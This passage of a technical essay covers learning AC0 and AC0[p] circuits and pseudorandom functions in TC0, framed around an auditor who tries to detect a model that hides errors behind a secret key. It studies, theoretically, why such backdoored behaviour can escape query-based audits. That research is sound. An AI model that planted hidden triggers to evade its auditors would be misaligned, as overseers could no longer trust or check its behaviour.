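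For n = 1,000, depth 3 and a million gates, (log M)² is about 400. Even if the suppressed constant is 1, the algorithm would have to estimate more than 2^960 coefficients, which is hardly better than estimating all 2^1000. But many functions in AC0 have their weight at much lower degrees than the theorem allows for. An auditor doesn't have to know in advance whether a given function is one of them, and can run the algorithm at degree 2 or 3 and measure its error rate on fresh examples.

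The rarer the behavior an auditor is looking for, the smaller ε must be. If a model errs on 1% of inputs, as in the earlier example with a secret key, and the auditor has examples labeled by whether the model erred, then always predicting "no error" is right 99% of the time. To be useful, the learned predictor therefore needs ε well below 0.01. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.001 triples the cutoff degree in Tal's bound.

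A learner that can choose its queries can run faster because most low-degree coefficients are negligible. Tal showed that all but ε of the weight lies on at most 2^(C·log log M·(log M)^(d−1)·log(1/ε)) coefficients, for some constant C. Trevisan's version of the algorithm uses queries to find the large coefficients directly, with Goldreich and Levin's method. Mansour had earlier used the same idea to reduce the time for polynomial-size DNFs to about n^(C·log log n), only slightly more than polynomial.

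### Two queries rule out strong pseudorandom functions

An auditor who can choose inputs needs far less effort to notice that an AC0 function is not random. A pseudorandom function is called strong if it looks random to every efficient party without the key, even on inputs of that party's choice. Linial and colleagues proved that AC0 contains none, and their test makes only two queries:

1. Query the function on a random input x.
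2. Flip one randomly chosen bit of x and query again. If the two answers match, guess that the function is in AC0. Otherwise, guess that it is random.

The test relies on average sensitivity, which is the number of single-bit flips that change the output, averaged over all inputs. It equals Σ |S| · f̂(S)² in the Fourier expansion, where |S| is the number of variables in S. For the two-bit AND, this is 1 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 = 1. Counting flips also gives an average of 1, because two flips change the output when both bits are true, one does when exactly one bit is true, and none do when both are false. A function with little weight at high degree has low average sensitivity, so a small change to a random input rarely affects the output.

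Rossman (2015), in *The Average Sensitivity of Bounded-Depth Formulas*, cites Boppana's bound that a depth-d circuit with M gates has average sensitivity at most (C·log M)^(d−1) for some constant C. Dividing the average sensitivity by the number of input bits, n, gives the probability that flipping a random bit of a random input changes the output. If n = 1,000,000, M = 2^30, d = 3 and C is taken as 1, the average sensitivity is at most 30² = 900, so the output changes with probability at most 900/1,000,000 = 0.0009, compared with 0.5 for a random function.

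Repeating the test makes it almost always correct. Suppose the auditor tries ten fresh pairs and guesses "random" if any pair gives two different answers. The auditor then mistakes the AC0 function for a random one less than 1% of the time. A random function is mistaken for AC0 only if all ten pairs match, which happens about 0.1% of the time. The key makes no difference, because the bound holds for every circuit of this size and depth, including the circuit each key produces.

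At n = 500, the same calculation gives a bound of 900/500 = 1.8, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. A sharper analysis would not help, because circuits of this size and depth can pass the test. For example, the parity of 250 of the 500 bits changes in exactly half of all single-bit flips, the fraction expected of a random function. A depth-3 circuit can compute this parity with about a million gates by splitting the 250 bits into 16 groups and combining the groups' parities. (An auditor could still detect the parity in other ways, since parities are easy to learn.) The test works only if n is large compared with (log M)^(d−1). This eventually holds for a polynomial-size family of fixed depth, because n outgrows any fixed power of log n.

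Two queries distinguish any AC0 function from a random one with constant advantage, a result that Ball, Ducros and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Pseudorandom Functions in AC0[2] in the Bounded-Query Setting*, place at the bottom of their comparison of circuit classes. The argument needs both queries because the second must be a neighbor of the first. Someone who sees the function only on random inputs will almost never see two neighbors when n is large, but can still use the low-degree algorithm, which takes quasi-polynomial time.

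### Uniform inputs and other distributions

Both the learning algorithm and the two-query test assume uniformly random inputs, in which every bit is an independent fair coin flip. The learning guarantee also bounds only the average error, so the learned function may still be wrong on rare triggers.

*Improved Learning of AC0 Functions* (Furst, Jackson and Smith, 1991) extended the algorithm to product distributions, where the bits are still independent but each may have its own probability μ of being 1. The extended algorithm estimates every μ from the examples, then replaces each bit x with (x − μ)/σ, where σ is the bit's standard deviation. It uses products of these rescaled bits in place of parities. AC0 functions have little weight at high degree in this expansion too. The running time stays quasi-polynomial in n but grows exponentially with β, the largest value of 1/μ or 1/(1 − μ) over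 all the bits. β is 2 for fair bits and 1,000 if some bit is 1 only once in a thousand inputs.

Furst and colleagues also describe an indirect method that handles strong bias better. A small circuit can turn fair bits into a biased one. For example, x₁ OR (NOT x₁ AND x₂) OR (NOT x₁ AND NOT x₂ AND x₃ AND x₄) is true with probability 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. The learner replaces each biased bit in the examples with fair bits from which such a circuit could have produced it. It then learns the combined circuit, which feeds the outputs of these small circuits into the original and is two layers deeper.

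*Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) extends Tal's bound, without the extra depth, to inputs in which every bit is 1 with the same probability p. The proof builds such an input by drawing two strings from this biased distribution and flipping a fair coin at each position to choose which string supplies the bit. The resulting input has the same distribution. Once the two strings are fixed, each input bit is a constant, a coin flip or a negated coin flip, so a circuit of the original size and depth computes the output from the coin flips.

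Learning is harder when the input bits are correlated. In 2026, Chandrasekaran, Gaitonde, Moitra and Vasilyan gave the first quasi-polynomial learner for some such distributions. They treat the bits as points in a network where each bit depends directly on only a few neighbors. Their proof requires that correlations fade with distance and that the number of points within a given distance grow only polynomially. Feng, Yang and colleagues removed the growth condition in *Learning AC0 under Locally Sampleable Graphical Models* (2026). Like the earlier group, they represent the correlated input as the output of a sampling procedure run on independent random values. The approximation by a low-degree polynomial holds for those values. A reverse procedure then recovers each value from only a few of the input bits, which carries the approximation back to the correlated input.

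The correlations must still be weak. In the Ising model, a standard example from physics, each pair of neighboring bits that agree multiplies a configuration's probability by a fixed factor. If every bit has at most four neighbors, the theorem of Feng and colleagues applies only if that factor is between about 0.88 and 1.14, where 1 means no correlation. The learner must also know the distribution in advance, but an auditor of a model for images or text has no description of its input distribution.

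Much less is known about learning AC0 functions under arbitrary distributions. Valiant's original 1984 definition of learning, which Servedio sets out in his survey, requires the learner to succeed under every distribution of inputs, with error measured under that same distribution. For every AC0 function and every distribution, some low-degree polynomial approximates the function well, but the proof gives no efficient way to find it. Furst and colleagues suggested adapting the expansion to the distribution of the examples and estimating the low-degree coefficients as before. They also report a counterexample by Smolensky showing that this does not work for all distributions.

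No one knows whether an efficient algorithm can learn even depth-2 AC0 circuits under arbitrary distributions. These include DNFs, and Valiant asked in 1984 whether DNFs could be learned efficiently. *DNF Learning via Locally Mixing Random Walks* (Alman, Nadimpalli and colleagues, 2025) surveys the running times achieved since then for a DNF with s terms.

| Inputs | Random examples only | Random examples and chosen queries |
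|---|---|---|
| Uniform | n^(C·log(s/ε)) | polynomial |
| Arbitrary distribution | n^(C·s), or 2^(C·n^(1/3)·log s·log n) | polynomial in n, times 2^s |

C is again a constant, which may differ between entries. With n = 1,000, s = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and every C set to 1, learning from random examples takes about 10^40 steps under the uniform distribution. Under an arbitrary distribution, the better of the two bounds is about 2^993, or 10^299, steps. Neither is feasible, but the gap shows how much it helps to assume a uniform distribution.

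Learning is easier under the uniform distribution because the algorithm can ignore long terms. A term with 20 literals is true on one in 2^20 inputs, so a thousand such terms together affect at most 0.1% of inputs. An arbitrary distribution can concentrate on the inputs that make long terms true, in which case the learner has to find those terms.

Alman and colleagues made some progress on this with chosen queries. Their algorithm starts from an input that makes the DNF true and flips random bits one at a time, using queries to keep the DNF true. It uses the bits that never change to guess which literals a term contains. In quasi-polynomial time, it produces a list of candidates that very probably includes at least one term of the DNF. When all the terms have the same length, Alman and colleagues can extend this method to learn the whole formula in quasi-polynomial time under any distribution.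 For general DNFs with more than a few terms, the bounds in the table's last row are still the best they report.

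## Pseudorandom functions and how TC0 computes them

AC0 contains no strong pseudorandom function, because two queries on neighboring inputs can distinguish any AC0 function from a random one. TC0 contains one if factoring large integers, or any of several other well-studied problems, is hard. In that case no efficient algorithm can learn all of TC0, so an auditor who can only query a TC0 model cannot count on learning to predict it.

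### The distinguishing game

A pseudorandom function is a family of functions F_K, one for each key K, with efficient methods for drawing a random key and for computing F_K(x) from K and x. A game between a referee and a distinguisher defines its security. The distinguisher is any algorithm that tries to tell F_K from a random function. The referee flips a coin. On heads, the referee draws a key and answers all queries with F_K. On tails, the referee answers with R, a function drawn at random from all functions with the same inputs and outputs. The distinguisher D can base each query on earlier answers, and it ends by outputting 0 or 1. Its advantage is

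|Pr[D outputs 1 when it queries F_K] − Pr[D outputs 1 when it queries R]|.

A random function on 128-bit inputs is too large to store, so the referee draws each answer at random when its query arrives and repeats that answer if the same query comes back.

Four numbers describe an attack: the key length κ, the number of queries q, the running time T and the advantage ε. F is usually called a strong pseudorandom function if every distinguisher that runs in time polynomial in κ has negligible advantage. Ball, Ducros and colleagues (2025) use a stricter standard, subexponential security, in *Strong Pseudorandom Functions in AC0[2] in the Bounded-Query Setting*. It requires a constant c > 0 such that no distinguisher running in time 2^(κ^c) has an advantage above 2^(−κ^c). With c = 1/2 and a 16,384-bit key, no distinguisher running for 2^128 steps may have an advantage above 2^(−128).

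An attacker who tries every key needs 2^κ steps but few queries. If κ = 128 and each answer is one bit, 256 answers are enough, because the chance that any of the 2^128 keys matches 256 random bits is at most 2^(−128). If the attacker is limited to a fixed number q of queries, no hardness assumption is needed. A random polynomial of degree q over a finite field takes independent, uniformly random values at any q + 1 points, so even a distinguisher with unlimited time can't tell it from a random function. But its key must grow with q, and a pseudorandom function has to withstand every polynomial number of queries with the same key.

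A weak pseudorandom function only has to look random to a distinguisher that receives its values on random inputs. For example, if we change a strong pseudorandom function with 128-bit inputs and outputs so that it outputs 0 on the all-zero input, a distinguisher that chooses its inputs can detect the change with one query. A billion random examples would include the all-zero input with probability about 3 × 10^(−30), so the function is still weakly pseudorandom.

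Many keyed functions fail both tests. For example, let F_K(x) be the parity of the bits of x that the key K selects. The parity of F_K(x) and F_K(y) always equals F_K(x ⊕ y), where x ⊕ y is x with its bits flipped wherever y has a 1. An adversary can check this with three chosen queries. Random examples also suffice, because each one gives a linear equation in the key bits, and slightly more than κ equations usually determine the key.

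### Why a pseudorandom function blocks learning

Valiant observed in 1984 that no efficient algorithm can learn a class that contains a strong pseudorandom function. The proof turns a learner into a distinguisher. Suppose an efficient learner can query any function in the class and, with probability at least 0.9, produces a predictor that is wrong on at most a quarter of uniformly random inputs. The functions here have one output bit. The distinguisher works as follows:

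1. Run the learner, and pass its queries on to the unknown function.
2. Draw 100 fresh random inputs and compare the predictor's answers with the function's.
3. Output 1 if at least 63 of them agree, and 0 otherwise.

If the unknown function is F_K and the learner has succeeded, the expected number of agreements is at least 75, and the probability of fewer than 63 is below 1%. If the function is random, the learner's queries reveal nothing about other inputs, so each fresh answer is a coin flip and the probability of 63 or more agreements is below 1%. The advantage is therefore at least 0.88, which contradicts the security of F.

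A predictor that is only slightly better than chance, right with probability 1/2 + γ, also gives a distinguisher, which needs a number of test inputs proportional to 1/γ². By the same argument, no efficient learner can learn a weak pseudorandom function from random examples. If a function withstands distinguishers that run for 2^(κ^c) steps, no learner that is much faster than that can learn it.

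A learner again lacks computing time, not data. For a 128-bit key, about 320 random examples are enough that, with 90% probability, every key consistent with them gives a function that agrees with F_K on at least three quarters of all inputs.

This applies to the earlier example of a model that errs when F_K(x) is below 10,000. If an auditor who could only query the model could pick out new inputs on which it errs noticeably more often than 1% of the time, the same method would distinguish F_K from a random function. Comparing F_K(x) with 10,000 takes only an AC0 circuit, so the faulty model is in TC0 whenever the clean model and F_K are. The circuit contains the key, however, so an auditor who reads the whole circuit and finds the key can compute F_K.

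### The tree construction and its depth

Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali defined pseudorandom functions in the mid-1980s and showed how to build them from a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that stretches a short random string into a longer one that no efficient test can distinguish from random. Such generators exist if one-way functions do. Their output is statistically far from random, because a generator that stretches n bits to 2n can produce at most 2^n of the 2^(2n) possible strings. A test with unlimited time could check whether a string is one of these. Goldwasser, in *Mathematical Foundations of Modern Cryptography*, traces much of the field to the idea of treating two distributions as the same when no efficient observer can tell them apart.

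Let G be a generator that doubles its input, and write G₀(s) and G₁(s) for the two halves of G(s). The key is a random string s, and the function is

F_s(x₁…xₙ) = G_{xₙ}(… G_{x₂}(G_{x₁}(s)) …).

On input 101, the circuit takes the second half of G(s), applies G and keeps the first half, then applies G again and keeps the second half. The construction forms a binary tree with s at the root, where each node's two children hold the two halves of G applied to that node's value. For 128-bit inputs the tree has 2^128 leaves, but computing one output takes only the 128 calls to G along a single path.

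The security proof replaces the labels with truly random strings, one level of the tree at a time. After n replacements, every leaf is random, and so is the function. A distinguisher that can tell the original function from the random one must also tell apart the functions before and after one of these replacements, and so can be used to distinguish outputs of G from random strings.

Each call to G needs the result of the previous call, so even if G has a constant-depth circuit, the circuit for F_s has depth proportional to n. TC0 allows only constant depth. An earlier construction by Naor and Reingold shortens the chain by repeatedly combining values in pairs until one remains. This takes about log n rounds, or 7 for 128-bit inputs, so the depth still grows with n. This doesn't rule out either function being in TC0, since shallower circuits might compute them, but nobody has a general method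 for finding such circuits.

### The Naor-Reingold function

Naor and Reingold, in *Number-Theoretic Constructions of Efficient Pseudo-Random Functions*, avoid the chain with a function whose steps merge into one multiplication. It uses a prime P, a prime Q that divides P − 1, and a number g of order Q, meaning that Q is the smallest positive exponent for which g^Q leaves remainder 1 modulo P. The secret part of the key consists of n + 1 random numbers a₀, a₁, …, aₙ between 0 and Q − 1. On an n-bit input x, the function is

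f(x) = g^(a₀ · product of all aᵢ with xᵢ = 1) mod P.

For example, let P = 23, Q = 11 and g = 4, with key (2; 3, 5, 7). Input 101 selects 3 and 7, so the exponent is 2 × 3 × 7 = 42. Since 4 has order 11 modulo 23, we can reduce the exponent modulo 11, which gives 9. The output is 4^9 mod 23 = 13. The table gives other values.

| Input | Exponent | Exponent mod 11 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
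| 100 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 010 | 2 × 5 = 10 | 10 | 6 |
| 110 | 2 × 3 × 5 = 30 | 8 | 9 |
| 101 | 2 × 3 × 7 = 42 | 9 | 13 |
| 111 | 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210 | 1 | 4 |

The function is still a tree construction, though it doesn't look like one. The root's label is g^(a₀), which is 16 in the example. At level i, an input bit of 0 keeps the current label and a 1 raises it to the power aᵢ. For input 101, the labels are 16, then 16³ = 2, then 2 again, then 2⁷ = 13, all modulo 23. Raising to one power after another multiplies the exponents, so a circuit can skip the intermediate labels and compute the whole exponent at once.

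The proof of security relies on the decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption, which is that no efficient algorithm given g, g^a and g^b for random a and b can tell g^(ab) from g^c for a random c with more than negligible advantage. In the table's first four rows, the output on 000 is h = 16, and the outputs on 100, 010 and 110 are h^3, h^5 and h^15. Predicting the fourth output from the other three would mean solving a Diffie-Hellman problem. This is easy with numbers this small, because one can list all the powers of 4, but no known classical method is feasible when P has thousands of bits.

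Naor and Reingold proved that a distinguisher with running time t and advantage ε yields an algorithm that breaks the Diffie-Hellman assumption with advantage ε/n, in time t multiplied by a polynomial in n. For n = 1,000, an advantage of 1% against the function would give an advantage of one in 100,000 against Diffie-Hellman. Unusually, the loss does not depend on the number of queries. The proof avoids this dependence by turning a triple (g^a, g^b, g^c) into as many fresh random triples as it needs, each satisfying c = ab exactly when the original does. The same method shows that, for fixed P and Q, the problem is either easy on every triple or hard on random ones.

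Whether the decisional assumption holds depends on the group. It fails if g generates all the nonzero numbers modulo P, because g^(ab) is then a square whenever g^a or g^b is one, and squares are easy to recognize. Restricting g to prime order removes this leak. The assumption also fails in some other groups where computing g^(ab) still seems hard. Shoup proved that no efficient algorithm that treats the group as a black box can break the assumption, but an attack might exploit how a particular group represents its elements.

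### Computing the function with majority gates

The claim that f is in TC0 means that for each fixed key there is a circuit of constant depth and polynomial size. The circuit may contain any numbers that its builder worked out from the key beforehand. It proceeds in four steps:

1. For each i, select aᵢ if xᵢ = 1 and the number 1 otherwise. This takes almost no circuitry, because each bit of the selected number is a constant, xᵢ or the negation of xᵢ. In the example, a₁ = 3 is 011 in binary and 1 is 001, so the three bits are 0, x₁ and 1.
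2. Multiply a₀ by all the selected numbers and take the remainder y modulo Q.
3. Use the bits of y to select from a stored list of g, g², g⁴, g⁸ and so on, modulo P.
4. Multiply the selected powers and take the remainder modulo P.

In the example, y = 9 is 1001 in binary, so the circuit selects 4^8 = 9 and 4^1 = 4 (modulo 23). It multiplies them to get 36, which leaves remainder 13 when divided by 23. The circuit needs the stored list because the usual way to compute g^y is to square g repeatedly, and each squaring has to wait for the previous one. Since g is part of the key, the builder can do all the squaring in advance.

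The circuit must still multiply many numbers and take remainders. Multiplying in pairs would take about log n rounds. Beame, Cook and Hoover found a better way in 1986, and Reif and Tate later showed that it fits in TC0. The circuit works modulo many small primes at once. Modulo a small prime, every nonzero number is a power of some fixed generator, so the circuit can look up the exponents in a table, add them and look up the result. Majority gates can add many numbers in constant depth. For instance, to multiply 2, 3 and 7 modulo 5, the circuit writes them as the powers 2^1, 2^3 and 2^1. The exponents add up to 5, and 2^5 = 32 leaves remainder 2, as does the true product, 42. The remainders modulo enough small primes determine the full product, and the circuit recovers it by adding stored constants.

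Threshold circuits can add many numbers in depth 2, divide in depth 3 and multiply many numbers in depth 4, so the function's two products and two divisions take depth at most 14. Naor and Reingold reduced this to 5 by merging steps. For instance, the circuit can use any sum of stored numbers that equals y modulo Q as the exponent, so it doesn't need to compute y itself. Krause and Lucks (2001) reduced the depth to 4 and showed that no pseudorandom function can be computed in depth 2. In 2004, Naor and Reingold left open whether depth 3 is enough.

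A class can be hard to learn even if it contains no pseudorandom function. *Quantum hardness of learning shallow classical circuits* (Arunachalam, Grilo and Sundaram, 2019) proves that no efficient algorithm can learn depth-2 threshold circuits under arbitrary distributions if a standard lattice problem is hard. The proof uses the decryption function of a public-key cryptosystem. An eavesdropper can generate examples of correct decryption by encrypting messages, so an algorithm that could learn the function from those examples could read other people's messages. Unlike the argument from pseudorandom functions, this one does not show that learning is hard on uniformly random inputs.

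### A version based on factoring

Factoring has a longer record as a hard problem than decisional Diffie-Hellman, and Naor and Reingold give a second function that is at least as secure. Here the modulus N is the product of two secret primes that both leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. The key contains a random square g modulo N, a random bit string r, and two random numbers for each input position, aᵢ,₀ and aᵢ,₁. Every input bit now selects a number, whether it is 0 or 1:

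f(x) = parity of the bits of g^(a₁,ₓ₁ · a₂,ₓ₂ · … · aₙ,ₓₙ) mod N at the positions where r has a 1.

The output is a single bit because the weaker assumption guarantees only that the full power is hard to compute, not that all its bits look random. Goldreich and Levin proved that if a value is hard to compute, the parity of a random subset of its bits is hard to predict.

The proof uses a generalized Diffie-Hellman problem, in which an attacker can request g raised to the product of any proper subset of the numbers a₁, …, aₙ and must compute g raised to the product of all n. Shmuely, and later Biham, Boneh and Reingold, proved that an efficient method for doing this modulo N would also factor N. The function has the same structure as the first one, so depth-5 majority circuits can compute it too. Servedio notes that the resulting barrier to learning those circuits holds even when the learner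 can choose its queries and the inputs are uniformly distributed.

Banerjee, Peikert and Rosen (2011) point out in *Pseudorandom Functions and Lattices* that both number-theoretic functions need extensive preprocessing and enormous circuits to reach constant depth. They regard the results as proving that such circuits exist but as having little practical use.

### A function based on lattices

The function of Banerjee and colleagues replaces exponentiation with multiplication and rounding. Its security depends on the hardness of the learning with errors problem, which Regev introduced in 2005. In this problem, s is a secret vector of n numbers modulo q. An attacker sees many random vectors a, each with the inner product of a and s modulo q plus a small random error, and has to distinguish these values from uniformly random ones. For example, if q = 100, s = (3, 7) and a = (12, 45), the inner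 product is 36 + 315 = 351, which is 51 modulo 100, and the attacker might see 53. Without the errors, the attacker could recover s with linear algebra.

A pseudorandom function must always give the same output on the same input, so it cannot draw a fresh error each time, and its key cannot store separate errors for all 2^n inputs. Banerjee and colleagues solved this problem by rounding each number modulo q to the nearest of p evenly spaced values, with p much smaller than q. For q = 100 and p = 10, the function turns 51 into 5, and the lost digit serves as the error.

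Rounding keeps the problem hard because a small error rarely changes the rounded value. An error of size at most B can change it only if the original value is near a rounding boundary, which happens for a random value with probability at most (2B + 1)·p/q. With B = 10, p = 10 and q = 10^9, that is about two in ten million. An attacker who could tell rounded inner products from random values could therefore solve learning with errors by rounding the noisy inner products.

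The pseudorandom function has the same subset-product form as the Naor-Reingold function:

F(x) = round(a · product of all sᵢ with xᵢ = 1).

In the version that fits in TC0, a and the sᵢ are polynomials in a variable z with n coefficients modulo q, and z^n equals −1. For example, take n = 2, q = 100, p = 10, a = 37 + 58z, s₁ = 1 + 2z and s₃ = 1 − z. For input 101, a · s₁ = 21 + 32z, and multiplying by s₃ gives 53 + 11z, which rounds to (5, 1). A constant-depth circuit can compute this using the values of the polynomials at n fixed points modulo q, where a product of polynomials becomes n separate products of numbers. The circuit for multiplying many numbers computes those products, and sums with fixed coefficients convert the results back to the coefficients of a polynomial. This version relies on ring learning with errors, the corresponding assumption for polynomials.

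The security proof uses a variant of F that adds a fresh small error after every multiplication. Under the assumption, the variant's outputs look random. Because the sᵢ have small coefficients, the errors stay small compared with q/p, and rounding almost always removes them. The variant then agrees with F on every query, so F looks random as well.

Because the errors grow with each multiplication, the proof requires both q and the ratio of q to the initial error to be about n^k for k input bits. The best known attacks take time around 2^(n/log(q/error)), up to smaller factors. If one ignores those factors and sets all constants to 1, handling 128 input bits and making attacks take 2^128 steps requires n ≈ 300,000 and numbers of about 2,300 bits. A tree-shaped version in the same paper rounds after each level, which reduces the n^k requirement to n^(log k) and makes n ≈ 12,000 enough, but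 its depth grows with log k.

Banerjee and colleagues conjecture that much smaller numbers are safe, since the errors occur only in the proof and the attacker never sees them. But if the sᵢ are uniformly random and k is too large compared with q, some factor is likely to be zero at each of the n points, so the function outputs 0 on the all-ones input. Choosing only sᵢ that have an inverse prevents this attack. Kim noted in 2020 that all the lattice constructions in this line still relied on a q larger than any polynomial in the security parameter, and proposed two new constructions.

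A lattice is a regular grid of points in n-dimensional space. For suitable parameters, solving random instances of learning with errors is as hard as approximating certain problems on the hardest lattices, a kind of guarantee that factoring lacks. The polynomial version has a similar guarantee, but only for lattices with extra algebraic structure, and the proof uses a quantum algorithm.

### What a quantum computer would break

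Shor's algorithm factors integers and computes discrete logarithms in polynomial time on a quantum computer. The exponents that the Naor-Reingold function hides are discrete logarithms, so an attacker could use the algorithm to recover them and predict new outputs. In the example with P = 23, the outputs 16, 2 and 6 on inputs 000, 100 and 010 have exponents 2, 6 and 10. The exponent for 110 must be 6 × 10/2 = 30, which is 8 modulo 11, so the attacker predicts the correct output, 4^8 mod 23 = 9. A large enough quantum computer could carry out this attack for a P of any practical size.

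| Function | Assumption | Circuit depth | Effect of a large quantum computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree construction | any one-way function | grows with n | depends on the one-way function |
| Diffie-Hellman function | decisional Diffie-Hellman | constant | broken |
| Factoring function | factoring | constant | loses its guarantee, and known attacks apply |
| Polynomial lattice function | ring learning with errors | constant | no efficient attack known |

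The lattice functions were the first low-depth pseudorandom functions with no known efficient quantum attack. Arunachalam and colleagues used them to study quantum learners, which can receive quantum examples that hold all inputs and outputs in superposition. A learner can use a quantum example to sample a set of variables with probability equal to the square of that set's Fourier coefficient. One quantum example is enough to identify an unknown parity, and quantum examples alone are enough to learn polynomial-size DNFs in polynomial time. But if no efficient quantum algorithm solves ring learning with errors, then none learns TC0, even with uniform inputs and quantum queries. Under a stronger assumption about the same problem, quantum learners for AC0 need quasi-polynomial time, which the algorithm of Linial and colleagues also takes.

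### How well supported the claim is

The argument that TC0 contains strong pseudorandom functions has three premises:

1. For every key, a constant-depth, polynomial-size circuit with majority gates computes the function. This is a theorem, which follows from the circuits for multiplication and division.
2. Any efficient distinguisher would yield an efficient algorithm for the underlying problem. This is also a theorem, for each of the three constant-depth functions.
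3. No efficient algorithm solves the underlying problem on random instances. This is an assumption.

The third premise needs to hold for only one of the problems. An efficient classical algorithm for factoring would remove the guarantee behind one function but would not affect the lattice function. Ball and colleagues list another basis for pseudorandom functions in TC0, a one-way function proposed by Goldreich in which each output bit depends on only a few input bits. These assumptions come from different areas of mathematics, though a single algorithmic discovery might break several of them.

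Refuting the claim itself would require showing that every keyed function in TC0 fails to be pseudorandom. Either an efficient learner for TC0 or a single efficient test that separates all TC0 functions from random ones would show this. The natural proofs barrier centers on this kind of test. Either the learner or the test could also be used to factor integers and solve ring learning with errors. A proof that P equals NP would refute the claim too, since it would make all polynomial-size circuits efficiently learnable.

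Even if the claim is true, it guarantees nothing at any particular key length. Goldwasser makes the same point about one-way functions, which may be feasible to invert on 512-bit inputs.

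## Classes between AC0 and TC0

An auditor can distinguish any AC0 function from a random one with two queries, while TC0 contains strong pseudorandom functions if factoring is hard. The classes in between add counting gates to AC0. If factoring is hard enough, one of these classes, AC0[2], contains functions that look random to every polynomial-time auditor. But an auditor with quasi-polynomial time and quasi-polynomially many chosen queries can learn every function in AC0[2]. Nobody knows whether an auditor with that much time but few queries could still detect these functions. This matters in practice because a vendor can limit how often an auditor queries a model but not how long the auditor computes.

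### Low-degree polynomials for AC0[p]

The attacks on AC0[p] use a theorem that Razborov and Smolensky proved in 1987. Every small AC0[p] circuit agrees with a low-degree polynomial on almost all inputs. For p = 2, the arithmetic is modulo 2, so addition is parity and multiplication is AND. A function's degree modulo 2 can be much lower than its Fourier degree. For example, the parity of 1,000 bits has Fourier degree 1,000, but modulo 2 it is x₁ + … + x₁₀₀₀, which has degree 1.

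Parity gates therefore don't raise the degree, but AND and OR gates do. The exact polynomial for the OR of 1,000 bits has degree 1,000. The parity of a random subset of the inputs approximates the OR. This parity is 0 if all inputs are 0, and 1 with probability 1/2 if at least one input is 1. The OR of t such parities, independently chosen, has degree t and is wrong with probability at most 2^(−t). The same method works for AND gates after negating the inputs and the output.

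In a circuit with M gates and depth d, replacing each gate with its approximating polynomial gives a polynomial of degree at most t^d. On any given input, this polynomial is wrong with probability at most M · 2^(−t) over the random choice of subsets, so some fixed choice gives a polynomial that is wrong on at most that fraction of all inputs. With M = 2^20, t = 30 and d = 3, the degree is at most 27,000 and the error is at most one in a thousand. For other primes p, the arithmetic is modulo p and the degree grows by a factor of at most (p − 1)^d.

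Random functions have no such approximation, because there are too few low-degree polynomials. In 100 variables, a polynomial of degree at most 10 has about 1.9 × 10^13 possible terms, so there are 2^(1.9 × 10^13) such polynomials, compared with 2^(1.3 × 10^30) Boolean functions.

### Natural proofs

To prove that some function lies outside a circuit class, one usually finds a property that the function has and that nothing in the class has. Razborov and Rudich (1999), in *Natural Proofs*, noticed that in nearly all known proofs this property also gives an efficient test for randomness. They call a proof natural if its property, or some narrower version of it, meets three conditions:

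- Usefulness: no function in the class has the property.
- Constructivity: given a function's truth table, which lists all 2^n outputs, an algorithm can check the property in time polynomial in 2^n.
- Largeness: at least a fraction 2^(−cn) of all functions have the property, for some constant c.

The proofs that parity is not in AC0 use the property that fixing all but a certain number of a function's variables never makes it constant. A random function has this property, and a depth-3 circuit that reads the truth table can check it.

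Smolensky's proof that parity is not in AC0[3] is less obviously natural. Let N = 2^n with n odd, and write functions as polynomials modulo 3 in variables that take the values 1 and −1. For a function f, the functions pf + q, where p and q range over all polynomials of degree below n/2, form a linear space whose dimension is between N/2 and N. If f is close to a low-degree polynomial, these functions have degree only slightly above n/2 on most inputs, which keeps the dimension near N/2. For parity, the dimension is N. Razborov and Rudich use the property that the dimension is at least 3N/4. They show that for every f, either f or the product of f and parity has this property, so at least half of all functions do. Checking it only requires computing the rank of a matrix.

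A natural proof against a class is also an attack on the class's pseudorandom functions. The attacker fixes all but m of the input bits, queries all 2^m settings of the rest, and applies the proof's test to the resulting truth table. For AC0[p], the test works against circuits with up to 2^(m^γ) gates, where γ is a positive constant that depends on the depth. A circuit with n^c gates is within this limit if m is at least (c · log n)^(1/γ), so a quasi-polynomial number of queries is enough, though that number can still be enormous. With γ = 1/2, c = 1 and n = 2^20, it is 2^400.

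By the same argument, if TC0 contains pseudorandom functions with subexponential security, no natural proof can show that a function lies outside TC0, because such a proof would give an attack on those pseudorandom functions. This barrier helps explain why nobody has separated TC0 from NC1. Shannon's counting argument avoids the barrier because it relies on the property of having no small circuit, which presumably no efficient algorithm can check. However, it does not identify a specific hard function.

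### Learning AC0[p] with chosen queries

A test that recognizes AC0[p] functions does not obviously help to predict them, and for almost three decades nobody had a learning algorithm for the class. *Learning Algorithms from Natural Proofs* (Carmosino, Impagliazzo and colleagues, 2016) gave one for every prime p. The algorithm learns any AC0[p] function f in quasi-polynomial time by querying f on inputs it chooses. For any chosen constant c, its predictions are wrong on at most a 1/n^c fraction of uniformly random inputs.

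The algorithm uses a construction by Nisan and Wigderson that turns a hard function into a pseudorandom generator:

1. Take a random string z of n² bits, and choose L sets of n positions in it so that any two sets share at most log L positions.
2. Apply f to the bits of z in each set. This gives a string of L bits.

If f is hard enough, this string looks random. Carmosino and colleagues apply the construction to a function they know is easy, a strategy they call "play-to-lose". The bit at position i is then an AC0[p] function of i, so the natural test can distinguish the string from a random one.

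Running the proof that the generator works for hard functions in reverse gives a predictor. If the test distinguishes the string from random bits, then at some position i its output carries information about whether bit i is correct. To predict f(x), the learner writes x into the n positions of set i and keeps the other bits of z fixed. Each earlier bit of the string depends on at most log L bits of x, so the learner can tabulate all its possible values in advance with at most L queries. It then guesses bit i, fills the later positions with random bits, and uses the test's output to decide whether to flip the guess. With L = 1,024, each table has at most 1,024 entries, and all the tables together take at most about a million queries.

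This predictor is right only slightly more than half the time, so the learner applies the method to an amplified function, such as the parity of f on several inputs. Even a weak predictor for that function yields an accurate one for f. Although AC0 is the weaker class, the method does not apply to it directly, partly because AC0 cannot compute the parities that amplification requires.

The learner's running time depends on how strong the lower bound is. A position i has log L bits, so the test works only if the circuit for the string has at most 2^((log L)^γ) gates. For a polynomial-size circuit, L must be quasi-polynomial. A natural proof against circuits of exponential size would allow a polynomial L, and so a polynomial-time learner.

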